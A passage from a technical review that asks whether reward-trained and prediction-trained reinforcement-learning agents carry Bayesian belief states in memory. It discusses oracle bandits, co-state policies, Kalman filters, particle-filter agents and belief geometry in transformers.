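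The predictive agent learned this strategy. The reward-only agent also learned to pull the oracle first, but then did not use the answer consistently. Kuo and colleagues measured the error in recovering the belief from each agent's memory state and from its bottleneck. The errors were 0.51 and 6.45 in the reward-only agent, compared with 0.14 and 0.08 in the predictive agent, though the reward-only agent's figures varied widely between training runs. These results suggest that the memory can contain the belief while the part of the network that chooses actions does not receive it.

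Prediction has an advantage here because even a bad choice teaches something useful. If the oracle returns 0.3 and the agent then pulls arm 7, the decoder learns that arm 7 gives a reward of 1 when the oracle returns 0.3. The reward-only agent learns only that the pull turned out worse than expected, and it needs many such results to work out which arm goes with which oracle value.

Reward alone can be enough to learn a similar task. In 2016, Wang and colleagues trained an LSTM agent on a five-pull version, and it learned to pull the informative arm once and then the target. They encoded each possible payoff as a separate input, so the network only had to link each input to an arm. Kuo and colleagues' agent received the payoff as a single number and had to divide its range into ten parts. It also had a simpler recurrent layer and a constant bonus for varied choices, whereas Wang and colleagues'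 agent was told the time step and trained with a bonus that gradually fell to zero. The encoding is a likely reason for the different results, but the two experiments do not separate its effect from those of the other differences.

### When training discourages exploration

The top two rows of the strategy table show that an agent earns less by asking the oracle if it cannot yet use the answer, which makes the start of training difficult. Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) call this a "chicken-and-egg problem" in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*. For example, a robot chef cannot learn to cook until it finds the ingredients, but it gains nothing from finding them until it can cook with them.

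In the oracle bandit, this problem is mild. Consulting the oracle beats random choice once the agent picks the target on more than about 14% of its later pulls, and an agent choosing at random already picks it on 10%. That may be why the reward-only agent did learn to consult the oracle.

Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, studied tasks that deter exploration more strongly. In their bandit, one known arm always gives a higher reward than the average arm but a lower one than the best. The RL² agent earned 56.1 on average, while Thompson sampling earned 123.3. Early in training, an agent that tries other arms cannot reliably return to a good one, so it learns to stop trying them. Norman and Clune's method, which trains one policy to explore and another to use what the first has found, earned 127.7.

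They also tested VariBAD, an agent whose memory is trained on prediction, in two other environments, and it did no better than RL² in either. In one, where the agent searches dark rooms for treasure, VariBAD and RL² both earned 0.2, while the two-policy method earned 2.0. Training a memory on prediction can help an agent use evidence, but does not ensure that the agent looks for evidence. Li, Klassen and colleagues (2023) also observed existing algorithms getting stuck on problems that require information-seeking, and addressed this by using the true environment state during training.

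### Transfer to a better sensor and to new arms

Kuo and colleagues tested whether a more Bayesian memory also generalizes better. They took agents trained on the dynamic Tiger at 70% accuracy and tested them at 80% without further training. The predictive agent's average return was −15.9, which they describe as near-optimal, and the reward-only agent's was −25.6. They attribute the gap to the predictive agent's better representation.

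The comparison does not establish that, because the reward-only agent had already fallen short at 70% and may simply have carried over a worse policy. A return of −15.9 is also about what an agent would get by listening at every step and never opening a door, which with these discounts is −15.7 over 30 steps and −17.4 over 40. An agent that could open a door before the tiger moved could do much better than this at 80%, so the description "near-optimal" suggests that the tiger can move first and that opening a door is not worth the risk. The best policy would then need no belief. The predictive agents' returns varied by 3.8, so they probably did not all listen at every step, but a good average return here is not evidence of accurate belief updating.

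The sensor change, from 70% to 80% accuracy, was also in the safer direction. After one growl at 80% accuracy, the belief should rise from 0.5 to 0.8, but an agent that still assumes 70% would reach only 0.7. It would be too cautious and would lose only a little reward by listening longer than necessary. An agent moved from 80% to 70% would be overconfident and would risk the penalty of 100, but the paper does not report that test.

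In a second experiment, the oracle bandit's target was always one of arms 1 to 5 at first, and then always one of arms 6 to 10. Both agents kept training after the change, and the predictive agent learned the new targets significantly faster. This shows that it relearned more efficiently, since an agent that already knew the oracle's rule for every arm would have needed no further training.

### Which parts of the predictive agent matter

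Kuo and colleagues also trained predictive agents without the KL penalty. On the two-armed bandit, the error in recovering the Bayesian counts from the bottleneck rose from 1.8 to 4.2. On the two hardest tasks, the agents' outputs no longer matched those of the Bayesian agent. The difference in return when they replaced the bottleneck with one estimated from the belief rose from 1.8 to 32.1 on the dynamic Tiger at 70%, and from 3.3 to 59.3 on the oracle bandit.

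On the symmetric dynamic bandit, removing the penalty cut the error in reconstructing the bottleneck from the belief from 1.09 to 0.45, possibly because the penalty discourages any change in the distribution, while a correct belief about a switching arm has to change even without new evidence. This explanation is only a guess, since the dynamic Tiger did not show the same improvement.

Another variant trained the encoder on reward as well as prediction. This gave no consistent improvement, and Kuo and colleagues attribute the better representation largely to predictive learning. That seems right for compactness, which mostly remained without the penalty, but on the hardest tasks the agent needed both the penalty and the predictions. In the oracle bandit, representations with only one or two dimensions led to poor returns and matched the belief poorly, while dimensions beyond what the task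 required did no harm.

### No belief, or no compact belief?

According to the paper's abstract, agents trained on reward "often fail to learn the compact, interpretable Bayes-optimal belief states". The paper's measurements are much stronger evidence that these agents' beliefs are not compact than that the agents have no beliefs. When both agents earned near-optimal returns, the belief could usually be recovered from the reward-only agent too, and on the Tiger tasks slightly more accurately than from the other agent. The reward-only agent failed more seriously on the oracle bandit, where it did not reliably act on what it had learned. But it had not reached the optimum on that task, so its memory is not evidence of what successful training on reward would produce.

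Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state as any function of the history that is sufficient for predicting the future. By that definition, a complete record of the history is a belief state, even if it stores far more than prediction requires. Under a stricter definition, where histories that lead to the same belief must also produce the same memory state, neither the reward-only agents nor the predictive agent's recurrent layer has a belief state.

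In *Bridging State and History Representations*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) prove that a recurrent memory sufficient for predicting rewards and observations is also sufficient for optimal values, but that the reverse need not hold. This is a reason to expect reward and prediction to have different effects.

This explains how a reward-trained memory can hold less than the full belief, as the two-node grid agent's does, but not why the memories of Kuo and colleagues' reward-only agents held more, because a complete recording is enough for both purposes.

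Ni and colleagues also found that the value of prediction depends on the task. Across 20 partially observable grid worlds where the agent earned a reward only for finishing, agents that also predicted observations learned faster on average than agents trained on reward alone. In separate, fully observable control tasks, they added up to 256 random, irrelevant inputs. As the number of these inputs grew, agents that predicted every observation got worse much faster than agents that predicted only their own next internal state.

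## Controllers whose memory may track value instead of belief

Training on reward favours a memory that leads to good actions, even if it does not hold a full belief. Two memory units were enough to predict value in the odour tasks, and the agents in the mazes tended to drop variables that did not affect reward. Leeftink and colleagues propose that the memory state of a controller, such as a network that moves a robot's joints, tracks a quantity called the co-state instead of a belief. The co-state is how much the future cost would change if the environment state were slightly different, and it comes from Lev Pontryagin's minimum principle in control theory.

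### The minimum principle

Control problems are usually about minimizing a cost, which is reward with the sign reversed. Let x be the environment state and u the control, and suppose the state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u while the controller pays a running cost of q(x) + c(u). Let V(x) be the lowest total cost still to come from state x. The co-state λ is the gradient of V. It has one number for each state variable, which gives the rate at which V rises as that variable rises. The control Hamiltonian combines these quantities:

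H = q(x) + c(u) + λ · (f(x) + g(x)u)

The first two terms are the present cost. The last is the rate at which the present motion raises or lowers future cost. According to the minimum principle, an optimal controller chooses the u that minimizes H at every moment. This condition is necessary for optimality but not sufficient. Given λ, the controller can choose u without computing future consequences, because λ already measures how changes in the state affect future cost.

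Suppose a cart on a track should stay near position 0. The control u is the cart's velocity, and the running cost at position x is ½x² + ½u². The lowest remaining cost is V = ½x², so λ = x. The part of H that depends on u is ½u² + λu, which is lowest at u = −λ. At position 2, the cart should therefore move back at speed 2. If effort were free and only the top speed limited the cart, it should move at top speed in a direction that depends only on the sign of λ. If effort cost a fixed amount per unit of speed, the cart should stay still whenever the size of λ was below that amount.

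The co-state also obeys a differential equation of its own:

λ̇ = −∇q − (∇ẋ)λ

Here λ̇ is the rate of change of λ, and ∇ẋ describes how the state's motion depends on the state. The right-hand side is affine in λ, meaning that it multiplies λ by something and adds something else. Leeftink and colleagues define a *co-state policy* as a recurrent policy with the same form:

ḣ = −F(y)h − b(y)

u = the control that minimizes c(u) + u · G(y)h

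where y is the observation and the network learns F, b and G. The term b(y) takes the place of the cost gradient, and F(y) takes the place of ∇ẋ.

State-space models, a modern family of recurrent cells, fit this definition because the observation alone sets the coefficients of their memory update. The LSTM and GRU don't fit it because their gates also depend on the old memory state, so the update is not affine in h.

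A matching form is weak evidence about what a network computes, as it was when Lambrechts and colleagues compared the memory update with the Bayes filter. Timing is also a problem, because the condition that fixes the co-state λ applies at the end of the episode, where λ must equal the gradient of the final cost, but a recurrent memory runs forwards from the start. A network can therefore track the co-state only if it has learned in training how future costs depend on what it has observed so far.

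### Linear systems, where the memory is both

The co-state and the belief are nearly the same thing in one well-studied class of problems, where the environment is linear, the noise is Gaussian and the cost is quadratic. The belief is then always a normal distribution, and the Kalman filter computes its mean, x̂. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the classical result for this case, the separation principle. The best controller runs a Kalman filter and then treats x̂ as if it were the true state.

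With a visible state, the co-state is λ = Px, where P is a matrix that depends on the dynamics and the costs. With a state that the controller can only estimate, the corresponding memory is

h = Px̂

Leeftink and colleagues show that this h follows an affine update and that the optimal control is a linear function of it, so the optimal controller is a co-state policy. Because P is invertible, x̂ = P⁻¹h, and a linear decoder can perfectly recover either the Bayesian estimate or the co-state from a memory that stores the other. Neither decoding nor mutual information can therefore be used here to determine which one the memory stores. For the cart, P = 1, so the two are equal.

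Tian and colleagues also show that a learner can arrive at this memory by predicting only costs, without trying to predict observations or environment states. Their method records one long run with random controls, then fits a quadratic function of the recent history to the total cost over the next few steps. It extracts a summary of the history from that function, and they prove that this summary approaches the Kalman estimate, apart from a change of coordinates, as the data increase. The recent history is enough because the influence of old observations fades exponentially.

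The proof requires that every direction of the environment state affect costs, either immediately or through later effects. If some variable never influenced the cost, a learner trained to predict costs would not need to track it. The theorem also applies to a regression method, and a recurrent network trained by gradient descent might not find the same solution. Still, the theorem weakens the contrast between value and belief, because in these problems a summary good enough to predict future costs has to contain the mean of the belief.

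### A Bayesian memory with no variable for uncertainty

A belief also includes a degree of uncertainty, and a memory can be exactly Bayesian without storing it. Suppose a single number x drifts by a random step of variance 1 between readings, and the sensor adds noise of variance r. Koopman (2020), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting*, derives the Kalman filter for this model. If p is the variance of the belief just before a reading y, then

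gain: k = p / (p + r)

new estimate = old estimate + k · (y − old estimate)

variance after the reading = k · r

p before the next reading = k · r + 1

With r = 1 and a known starting position, the gain is 0.5 at the first reading, then 0.6, then 0.615, and it settles at 0.618. Alyami and Das, in *The Role of Kalman Gain and Noise Covariance Selection on the Convergence*, derive the same filter from Bayes' rule and likewise describe a gain that converges to a constant. From then on, the exact Bayesian mean is

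new estimate = 0.382 · old estimate + 0.618 · y

This is a leaky average. Bayes' rule requires the leak here because x keeps moving, so old readings should count for less. In the Tiger problem, a leak was a mistake because the tiger stays put. The variance of the belief is always 0.618, so the agent doesn't need to store it in memory, and the constant is built into the network's weights. A researcher who searched this agent's memory for a unit that represents uncertainty would find none, even though the agent updates its estimate perfectly.

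The arrangement stops working if the sensor gets worse. With a sensor variance of 4, Koopman's formulas give a gain of 0.390, but an agent with fixed weights still uses 0.618.

| Sensor variance | Gain in use | Variance of the agent's error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.618 (correct) | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.390 (correct) | 1.56 |
| 4 | 0.618 (left over from the old sensor) | 1.96 |

The fixed gain makes the error variance about 25% larger than necessary. The agent is also overconfident, in that its weights would be right for an error variance of 0.62 and the real one is more than three times that. The agent receives evidence of the change, because the variance of the gap between each reading and its estimate rises from 2.6 to 7.0. But a memory that holds only the estimate cannot record how large the recent gaps were.

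An agent would need a second variable if it had trained with many different sensors or if its sensor sometimes failed. With r = 1, the correct gain at the next reading is 0.724 after one missed reading and 0.783 after two, because x has had longer to drift. The agent's memory must therefore reflect how long it has gone without a reading.

This is a problem for the claim that memory need hold only what the optimal action depends on. In a linear system the best action depends on x̂ and not on the uncertainty, so the co-state Px̂ is all the controller needs to act now. But the controller must also use its memory to interpret the next reading and update, and when the uncertainty varies, that takes more than the co-state.

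### Where the gradient is not enough

Linear systems are also special in that no action gives the controller better information than any other. But in the latent goal cart that Kuo and colleagues used, an agent at the midpoint of the track has to move before its reward can reveal which side the goal is on. Suppose the agent has a belief of 0.5. The gradient points right if the goal is on the right and equally strongly left if the goal is on the left, so the average is zero. A controller that acted on this average would stay at the midpoint and never find out which side the goal is on.

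The gradient fails here because it comes from a problem in which the controller can see the state and has nothing to learn. One could instead differentiate the value of a belief, which includes the value of information, but computing that gradient generally requires the belief or something equivalent. Leeftink and colleagues acknowledge that their policies work from a single estimate. They suggest handling uncertainty about the dynamics with several parallel memory states, one for each hypothesis. Such a set of memories would be much like a belief, but they leave experiments with it to future work.

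### Does reward produce a co-state memory?

One way Leeftink and colleagues tested their idea was to add a *co-state loss* to some agents' usual actor-critic training on reward. This loss pushes the actor's memory state towards the gradient of the critic's value estimate.

An earlier version of the paper used eight simulated control tasks. At every step the whole observation went blank with probability 0.5, so the agents had to rely on memory. The loss improved GRU agents substantially on most of the walking and running tasks. It slowed learning slightly on easier tasks, such as swinging up a pole, and slightly hurt performance on a task in which a finger turns an object. It made little difference for another kind of recurrent cell. When the researchers raised the blanking rate to 75%, every agent performed worse. The co-state agents generally kept their lead, but they were no more robust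 to the change.

The agents trained without the extra loss are more relevant to what reward teaches. On a task in which a simulated walker has to stand, the researchers tracked one minus the cosine of the angle between the memory state and the critic's gradient. For the GRU trained on reward alone, this stayed near 1 throughout training while the return rose, so the two vectors were roughly at right angles. By itself, this is weak evidence that the memory does not hold the co-state, because any two unrelated directions in a space of many dimensions are nearly at right angles. A network could also hold the co-state perfectly in different coordinates. For example, renumbering the memory's units would change the angle but not what the agent can do.

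The later version of the paper uses a linear probe, which doesn't depend on the coordinates. Because the co-state is a function of the environment state, a memory that tracks the state will automatically contain some of the co-state. The paper therefore also tests whether the memory contains more information about the co-state than a linear probe could get from the true state. Agents trained with the co-state loss passed this test, but agents trained on reward alone mostly did not.

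So the evidence is against this structure emerging spontaneously too. A reward-trained memory that fails the test might hold an estimate of the state, as the belief account would have it, or some mixture of useful features that is neither a belief nor a co-state. (The test also has a blind spot. In a linear-Gaussian problem the state explains the whole co-state, so even an ideal co-state memory would fail.)

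The later version adds two simulated humanoid robots, the Unitree H1 and the Berkeley Humanoid. On the Berkeley robot, the researchers tried three strengths of the loss, and all three improved the GRU's return over reward alone, though one strength had only three training runs. These results show that the gradient is a useful training target, but not that networks learn it without the added loss. The walking tasks may also require little inference. On the H1, a network with no recurrent memory earned 77.9 from the latest observation alone and 99.1 from the last eight, but did worse with the last sixteen.

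### Loops in the memory of trained agents

In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined trained memories without first deciding what they should contain. They studied agents in small mazes and in Procgen, a set of arcade-style games with randomly generated levels. The maze agents saw only the three-by-three block of squares around them. They compared simple recurrent networks, GRUs and Mamba, a state-space model. They trained some agents with proximal policy optimization and others with evolution strategies, which make random changes to the weights and favour those that score well.

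Each agent played the same maze or level several times in a row and kept its memory between attempts. Once it had found a good route and was repeating it, its memory state traced a closed loop, returning to almost exactly the same point after each attempt. These loops appeared with all the architectures and both training methods. When the researchers disturbed the memory, it usually drifted back to the loop, though recovery took much longer in two games with many moving enemies or fish.

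Li and colleagues measured stability by running two copies of an agent from slightly different starting points. They averaged the logarithm of the factor by which the difference between the copies grew at each step. This average, called a finite-time Lyapunov indicator, is negative if the copies converge. It was mostly negative for trained agents and positive for random networks. They attribute this to the memory receiving much the same sequence of observations on each attempt. If every step shrinks differences by 5%, only about 8% of the original difference remains after an attempt of 50 steps, and repeated attempts pull all nearby memory states onto one loop.

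A loop in an agent's memory can sustain itself in the real environment only if the actions it calls for lead to the observations that drive it. When the researchers started a GRU's memory from 100,000 random points and replayed a recorded sequence of observations, many of the resulting loops called for actions that would not have led to those observations.

The loops also reflected what the agents did. Similar routes had loops in similar places, and distances between routes correlated with distances between loops at 0.75 to 0.95 in three settings. A method that looks for matching directions in the two sets of data found ten with correlations above 0.7, but only about three matching directions in the control. However, the control used random vectors, each adjusted to produce the right action. A random network fed the real observations would have been a harder test, because its memory would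 reflect the route through the reservoir effect.

A further experiment with the maze GRU avoids this weakness by intervening on the memory. Agents that started with an empty memory typically took about 250 steps to settle on a good route, while agents given a memory state from the finished loop took about 50. They still took about 50 when the researchers kept only the directions that matched the routes and randomized the rest of the memory, but took about 250 when the researchers randomized those directions and kept the rest. This is direct evidence that the agents' actions depend on the contents of those directions, which the use claim requires and decoding cannot show.

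It is less clear whether the directions contain a belief about the maze's layout or only the route to the goal. Either would let the agent go straight to the goal. If a wall appeared across the path, an agent with a belief about the layout could look for the next best route, while an agent with only a stored route would have to search again.

The loops are consistent with a memory that tracks either belief or value. When an agent repeats a route it knows, its position, its belief about its position and the gradient of its value all go through the same sequence on every attempt, so a memory that tracked any of them would trace a loop. The loops do count against a memory that keeps a growing record of everything that has happened, a possibility that decoding could not exclude, because such a memory would never return to its starting point.

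Stability also doesn't show whether a memory is Bayesian, because a Bayesian memory should forget only if the thing it tracks can change. If two copies of the Tiger counter start one unit apart and receive the same growls, they stay one unit apart, for an indicator of 0. The difference between two copies of the random-walk filter shrinks to 0.382 of its size at each reading, for an indicator of −0.96. Both memories are exactly Bayesian. The leaky Tiger memory is not, yet its indicator of −0.69 falls between the two.

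A test of belief updating would have to look at the agent's first attempts, when it is still discovering the walls and its belief about the maze should be changing most. Li and colleagues analysed the memory after it had settled and left the earlier period to future work.

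## Agents built to carry an explicit belief

Some agents are designed to carry an explicit belief, and comparing them with plain recurrent agents is one way to test whether training on reward already teaches recurrent agents to filter well. If it does, an explicit belief should add little. Two early examples are deep variational reinforcement learning, by Maximilian Igl and colleagues (2018), and VariBAD, by Luisa Zintgraf and colleagues. In the first, the agent learns a model of its environment and tracks the state with particles. In VariBAD, a recurrent encoder outputs the mean and variance of a distribution over tasks, and the policy receives both. A higher return for agents with an explicit belief does not prove that the plain agents lacked one, because these designs usually add training signals as well.

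### A mean and an uncertainty term

*Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Xiao, 2026) describes an agent whose memory has two parts, one summarizing what the evidence points to and the other how uncertain that is. RWKV is a family of recurrent networks that can process long training sequences in parallel, but the experiment used a simpler stand-in. This stand-in keeps running statistics of the readings, converts them into a mean and an uncertainty, and passes both to the policy and the value estimate. The designer supplies no model of the environment, although these two statistics suit the task well.

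Each episode has a hidden label, +1 or −1, and a hidden noise level σ between 0.3 and 1.2. At every step the agent receives a reading equal to the label plus Gaussian noise. It can then wait, for a reward of −0.05, or guess the label, for a reward of +1 if right and −1 if wrong. If the agent knew σ, the log odds in favour of +1 would be 2 · (sum of the readings) / σ².

Suppose two readings add up to 1. The probability of +1 is 0.996 if σ is 0.6, but only 0.80 if σ is 1.2. In the first case the agent should guess, because another reading could raise its expected reward by less than 0.01. In the second, it should wait, because another reading raises the expected reward for guessing from 0.60 to 0.72. A good agent therefore has to estimate σ from how much the readings disagree.

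Xiao trained three versions of each agent and also tested them with σ between 1.2 and 1.8, noisier than anything in training.

| Agent | Return, training noise | Return, noisiest training episodes | Return, heavier noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.909 | 0.809 | 0.630 |
| Plain recurrent summary | 0.924 | 0.820 | 0.643 |
| Mean and uncertainty | 0.919 | 0.822 | 0.650 |

The two recurrent agents differed by less than the reported variation, so the uncertainty term had no clear effect. This is only weak evidence that the plain memory already tracked uncertainty, because even the agent with no memory, which could wait for an extreme reading, did nearly as well.

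Xiao also measured calibration, the agreement between an agent's probabilities and how often it is right. Under heavier noise, the average calibration error rose from about 0.02 to 0.164 for the plain agent and 0.160 for the other. These probabilities came from the agents' preferences between the two guesses, which need not match their beliefs, because an agent that is 80% sure should still choose the more likely label every time.

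In another version, Xiao trained the two memory parts to match the correct posterior, computed from the simulator. Return under heavier noise fell to 0.634 and the calibration error rose to 0.170. Xiao suggests that the extra training made the agent too specialized to the original noise levels.

### Particle filters inside the agent

In *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, the agent's policy uses particles from a particle filter, whereas Lambrechts and colleagues used such a filter only to measure their agents. The designers supply the filter, including the rules by which particles move and gain or lose weight. An encoder network turns the weighted particles into a fixed-length vector that does not depend on their order, and the policy receives this vector along with the variables that the agent can observe directly.

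In the Ant Tag task, a simulated four-legged robot must find and touch a moving target that it can see only at close range. When the robot sees nothing, the filter lowers the weights of particles near it, which shifts the belief towards places the robot has not searched. The table gives success rates for this task and two variants. Deep Sets is an encoder that processes each particle separately and adds up the results.

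| Task | Recent frames, no particles | Mean and covariance of particles | Particles through Deep Sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Tag | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Lantern Ant Tag (shorter sight) | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| Hideout Ant Tag (target near one of two dens) | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.75 |

Adding particles produced large gains on the first two tasks, but the agent without them saw only its last eight frames, in episodes of up to 400 steps. The gains therefore show that a belief is more useful than a short window of observations. The comparison did not include a recurrent agent, so it does not show what such an agent lacks. On the hideout task, the agent without particles also received the prior probabilities of the dens, and adding particles barely improved performance.

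Tan and Xu (2026) included recurrent baselines in *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters*. Their agent has to learn the model that its filter uses.

1. Fit neural networks that predict how the environment state changes and what observations it produces.
2. Run a particle filter with these networks in place of the true T and O.
3. Treat each particle as if it were the true state, and simulate a few steps of the learned policy from there. Add a value estimate for the rest of the episode.
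4. Average these results over the particles for each candidate action, and take the best action.

The planner thus uses the particles one at a time, and no network takes them all as input together. The averaging also assumes that the agent will know the true state after its next action, a shortcut called QMDP. Under that assumption, gathering information has no value. In Kuo and colleagues' oracle bandit, a QMDP planner with a perfect belief would never consult the oracle, because it would expect to learn the target anyway. It would search the ten arms in turn and earn little more than half as much as an agent that consults the oracle.

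Tan and Xu prove that each step of planning over beliefs before taking the shortcut shrinks the resulting error by at least a factor of γ, the discount factor. On a modified Tiger problem with γ = 0.8, the error fell from 0.314 with no such steps to 0.022 with twelve. They also compared the filter's belief with the exact belief on this problem, using the correct model. The average error in the probability was 0.144 with 8 particles and 0.012 with 512.

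The robot experiments used a learned model and applied the shortcut from the start. Tan and Xu hid either the positions or the velocities of four simulated robots and compared their agent with two recurrent agents trained on reward. Their agent was broadly competitive with the better recurrent agent on Hopper and Walker2d. On HalfCheetah, it did well when velocities were hidden but poorly when positions were hidden. On Ant, it learned a good policy within a few thousand steps, but with longer training the original version collapsed to average returns of −396 and −518. A corrected version reached 893 and 822. Tan and Xu found that the decisive change was updating the policy once every ten steps instead of at every step.

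These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of a belief, because the particle agent also had a GRU memory, a learned model and a planner. In a simpler task where the agent observed position but not velocity, the particle belief diverged when the agent's networks had no recurrent memory and converged when they had a GRU, so the filter did not replace recurrent memory there. In a simulation of an app that suggests walks to its users, an agent given a suitable linear model usually beat the one that had to learn its model.

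### Recurrent networks trained on the true state

A recurrent network can also learn to output a belief if its training data include the true environment state. Macrì, Jaimungal and Lillo (2026), in *Deep reinforcement learning for optimal trading with partial information*, trained agents to trade on a simulated price signal. The signal tends to return to a level of 0.9, 1.0 or 1.1, but the level switches at random and the agent cannot observe it. Over a short time Δt, the expected change in the signal S is approximately

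κ · Δt · (expected level − S)

where κ is the speed of return. If S is 1.0 and the agent gives 1.1 a probability of 0.8 and 0.9 a probability of 0.2, the expected level is 1.06 and the agent should expect a rise.

Their best agent learns in two stages. First, a GRU reads a window of recent signal values and outputs a probability for each level. Training lowers its log loss on the true levels, which the simulator provides. By the same argument that Ortega and colleagues used for predictions, this loss is lowest when the output is the posterior given that window. Second, a trading policy learns from reward, taking the GRU's probabilities, the current signal and the agent's holdings as inputs. The designers supply the number of levels and the true level for every training example, but not the switching probabilities or the equation for the signal.

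The GRU's output differed from the exact Bayes filter's by a total variation distance of 0.091 with a window setting of 10, so about 9% of the probability was on the wrong levels. The distance was 0.070 with a setting of 20 but rose to 0.121 with 100. More history can only help an exact filter, so the network had not learned to use the longer window well.

The plain recurrent agent also had a GRU, but it was trained on reward together with the policy. The table gives average rewards over 500 test episodes of 2,000 trades each. In the harder settings, the speed of return and the volatility also switch at random.

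| Extra input to the trading policy | Only the level switches | Level and speed switch | Level, speed and volatility switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory trained on reward | 15.70 | 8.03 | 1.28 |
| Forecast of the next signal value | 8.69 | 2.95 | −0.08 |
| Probabilities trained on true levels | 25.65 | 15.59 | 4.52 |

In the first setting, an agent with no extra input earned 8.82 and an agent that was told the true level earned 110.17. The memory trained on reward had therefore learned something useful, but the explicit probabilities helped much more. None of the five agents received the exact filter's output, so it is unclear how much of the remaining gap a perfect belief could close.

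Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) made more general use of true states in *Learning Belief Representations for Partially Observable Deep RL*. Their agent, Believer, trains in three phases. First, an encoder learns to compress each true state, keeping what affects future rewards and dropping what the agent can already observe. A recurrent network then learns to generate samples of this compressed state from the history. Finally, the policy learns to act on the current observation and a set of these samples, which serve as the belief. The designers do not supply a transition or observation model, but training requires access to the true state.

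In the Sphinx task, one of three boxes contains a reward of 1, and opening any box ends the episode. The agent can ask a sphinx, which reveals the right box for one step, but asking subtracts 0.2 from the agent's reward. Asking and then choosing correctly earns 0.8, while guessing earns 0.33 on average. Believer learned to ask, but a recurrent agent trained on reward with proximal policy optimization did no better than guessing. Believer also had the highest return in the other four environments. In one of them, the sphinx gives a random answer half of the time, so a good agent has to combine several answers.

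The evidence about belief quality is less precise than in the trading study. Wang and colleagues plotted the samples in Sphinx. The samples formed a separate cluster for each box if the agent had asked, and spread over all three clusters if it had not. This pattern fits the correct belief, but the plot does not measure the error in the probabilities.

### A missing belief or easier training?

Wang and colleagues also varied the penalty for asking. If an agent asks and then picks the right box with probability p, its expected reward is p minus the penalty, so at a penalty of 0.3 asking beats guessing only if p is above 0.63. Early in training p is about one third, so asking lowers its expected reward. When there was no penalty, all the methods found a nearly optimal policy, including the recurrent agent, which could evidently remember the answer and act on it. It failed at higher penalties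 because of the chicken-and-egg problem that Liu and colleagues described. Believer's policy is easier to learn at first because Believer's memory records the answer before the policy has learned to use it.

At a price of 0.3, only Believer succeeded. At 0.2, an agent whose value estimate used the true state during training also made some progress, although its policy had no explicit belief, so extra supervision can help by itself. Believer failed on Sphinx when Wang and colleagues removed the compression and trained it to model whole images of the state, which shows that an explicit belief was not enough. Most of an image is easy to predict without knowing which box is right, so a model can score well without learning the fact the agent needs.

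The particle experiments distinguish the two explanations better because they change the training but not the belief. In the Faint Beacon task, the agent receives particles that represent radio signals from five beacons and has to go to the one that transmits least often. With a Set Transformer, an encoder that can compare particles, the agent succeeded in 12% of episodes when it learned from reward alone. When researchers trained the encoder to predict the target's location before training the policy, success rose to 88%. In a task about identifying a number from noisy readings, similar training raised success from 22% to 87%. The agent had the same information in both cases, so its earlier failures cannot have come from a missing belief.

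Similarly, some of the advantage of the explicit probabilities in the trading results likely comes from the labels. With a constant speed of return, a perfect forecast of the next signal value would reveal the expected level, yet the forecasting agent earned no more than the agent with no extra input. The forecasting network probably had a much harder time learning, because the next value is mostly noise, whereas a label gives the level directly.

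The contents of the reward-trained trading agent's memory are still unknown. Macrì and colleagues compared the supervised network with the exact filter, but they treated the reward-trained GRU's memory as uninterpretable. Fitting a decoder to that memory would show whether the level probabilities could be recovered from it. If they could, the agent would resemble Kuo and colleagues' reward-only agent, whose memory held the answer in the oracle bandit although its policy could not use it reliably. Another control would train the reward-trained agent's memory on the same labels as a side task, without giving its policy the probabilities. If that agent performed as well as the one given the probabilities, the advantage would have come from the labels and not from the explicit belief.

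## Networks trained on prediction, and language-model agents

Macrì and colleagues' trading network gave useful probabilities when it learned to predict the true price level. Much of the clearest evidence for beliefs inside networks also comes from training on prediction, but mostly in transformers, which have no memory state and instead take in the whole sequence so far at every step. A transformer's attention layers carry information from earlier positions to later ones, and its multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process each position separately. All these layers read from and add to one vector per position, called the residual stream. A language model is a transformer trained to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. An agent built on a language model rereads its history instead of carrying a summary of it.

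### Beliefs as points in a triangle

A hidden Markov model is a POMDP without actions or rewards. Its state changes at random, and it emits a symbol at every step. The Mess3 model has three states, A, B and C, and a symbol for each. The main example in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) is a version of Mess3 that stays in its state with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.15. It then emits the symbol of its new state with probability 0.6 and each of the other symbols with probability 0.2.

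A belief over three states consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle called the belief simplex. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the centre represents equal probabilities. The Bayes filter moves the point after every symbol.

| Symbols so far | Belief in A | Belief in B | Belief in C | Probability that the next symbol is A |
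|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.392 |
| A, A | 0.735 | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.422 |
| B, A | 0.513 | 0.316 | 0.171 | 0.373 |

The points for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer to predict the output of a Mess3 process, then fitted a linear regression from the 64 numbers in its final residual stream to the correct belief. The regression reproduced the fractal, even when fitted on only 20% of the data and tested on the rest. The pattern emerged gradually during training and collapsed to the centre of the triangle when they shuffled which belief went with which sequence.

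In Mess3, the probabilities of the next symbol determine the belief, so a network that represented only those probabilities would produce the same picture. Shai and colleagues therefore used a second process, which emits two random bits, then a 1 if they differ or a 0 if they match, and repeats. An observer of this process can have 36 distinct beliefs, many of which give the same forecast for the next symbol. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, but matched distances between next-symbol forecasts with an R² of only 0.31. The network therefore distinguished between beliefs that differ only in their forecasts for later symbols.

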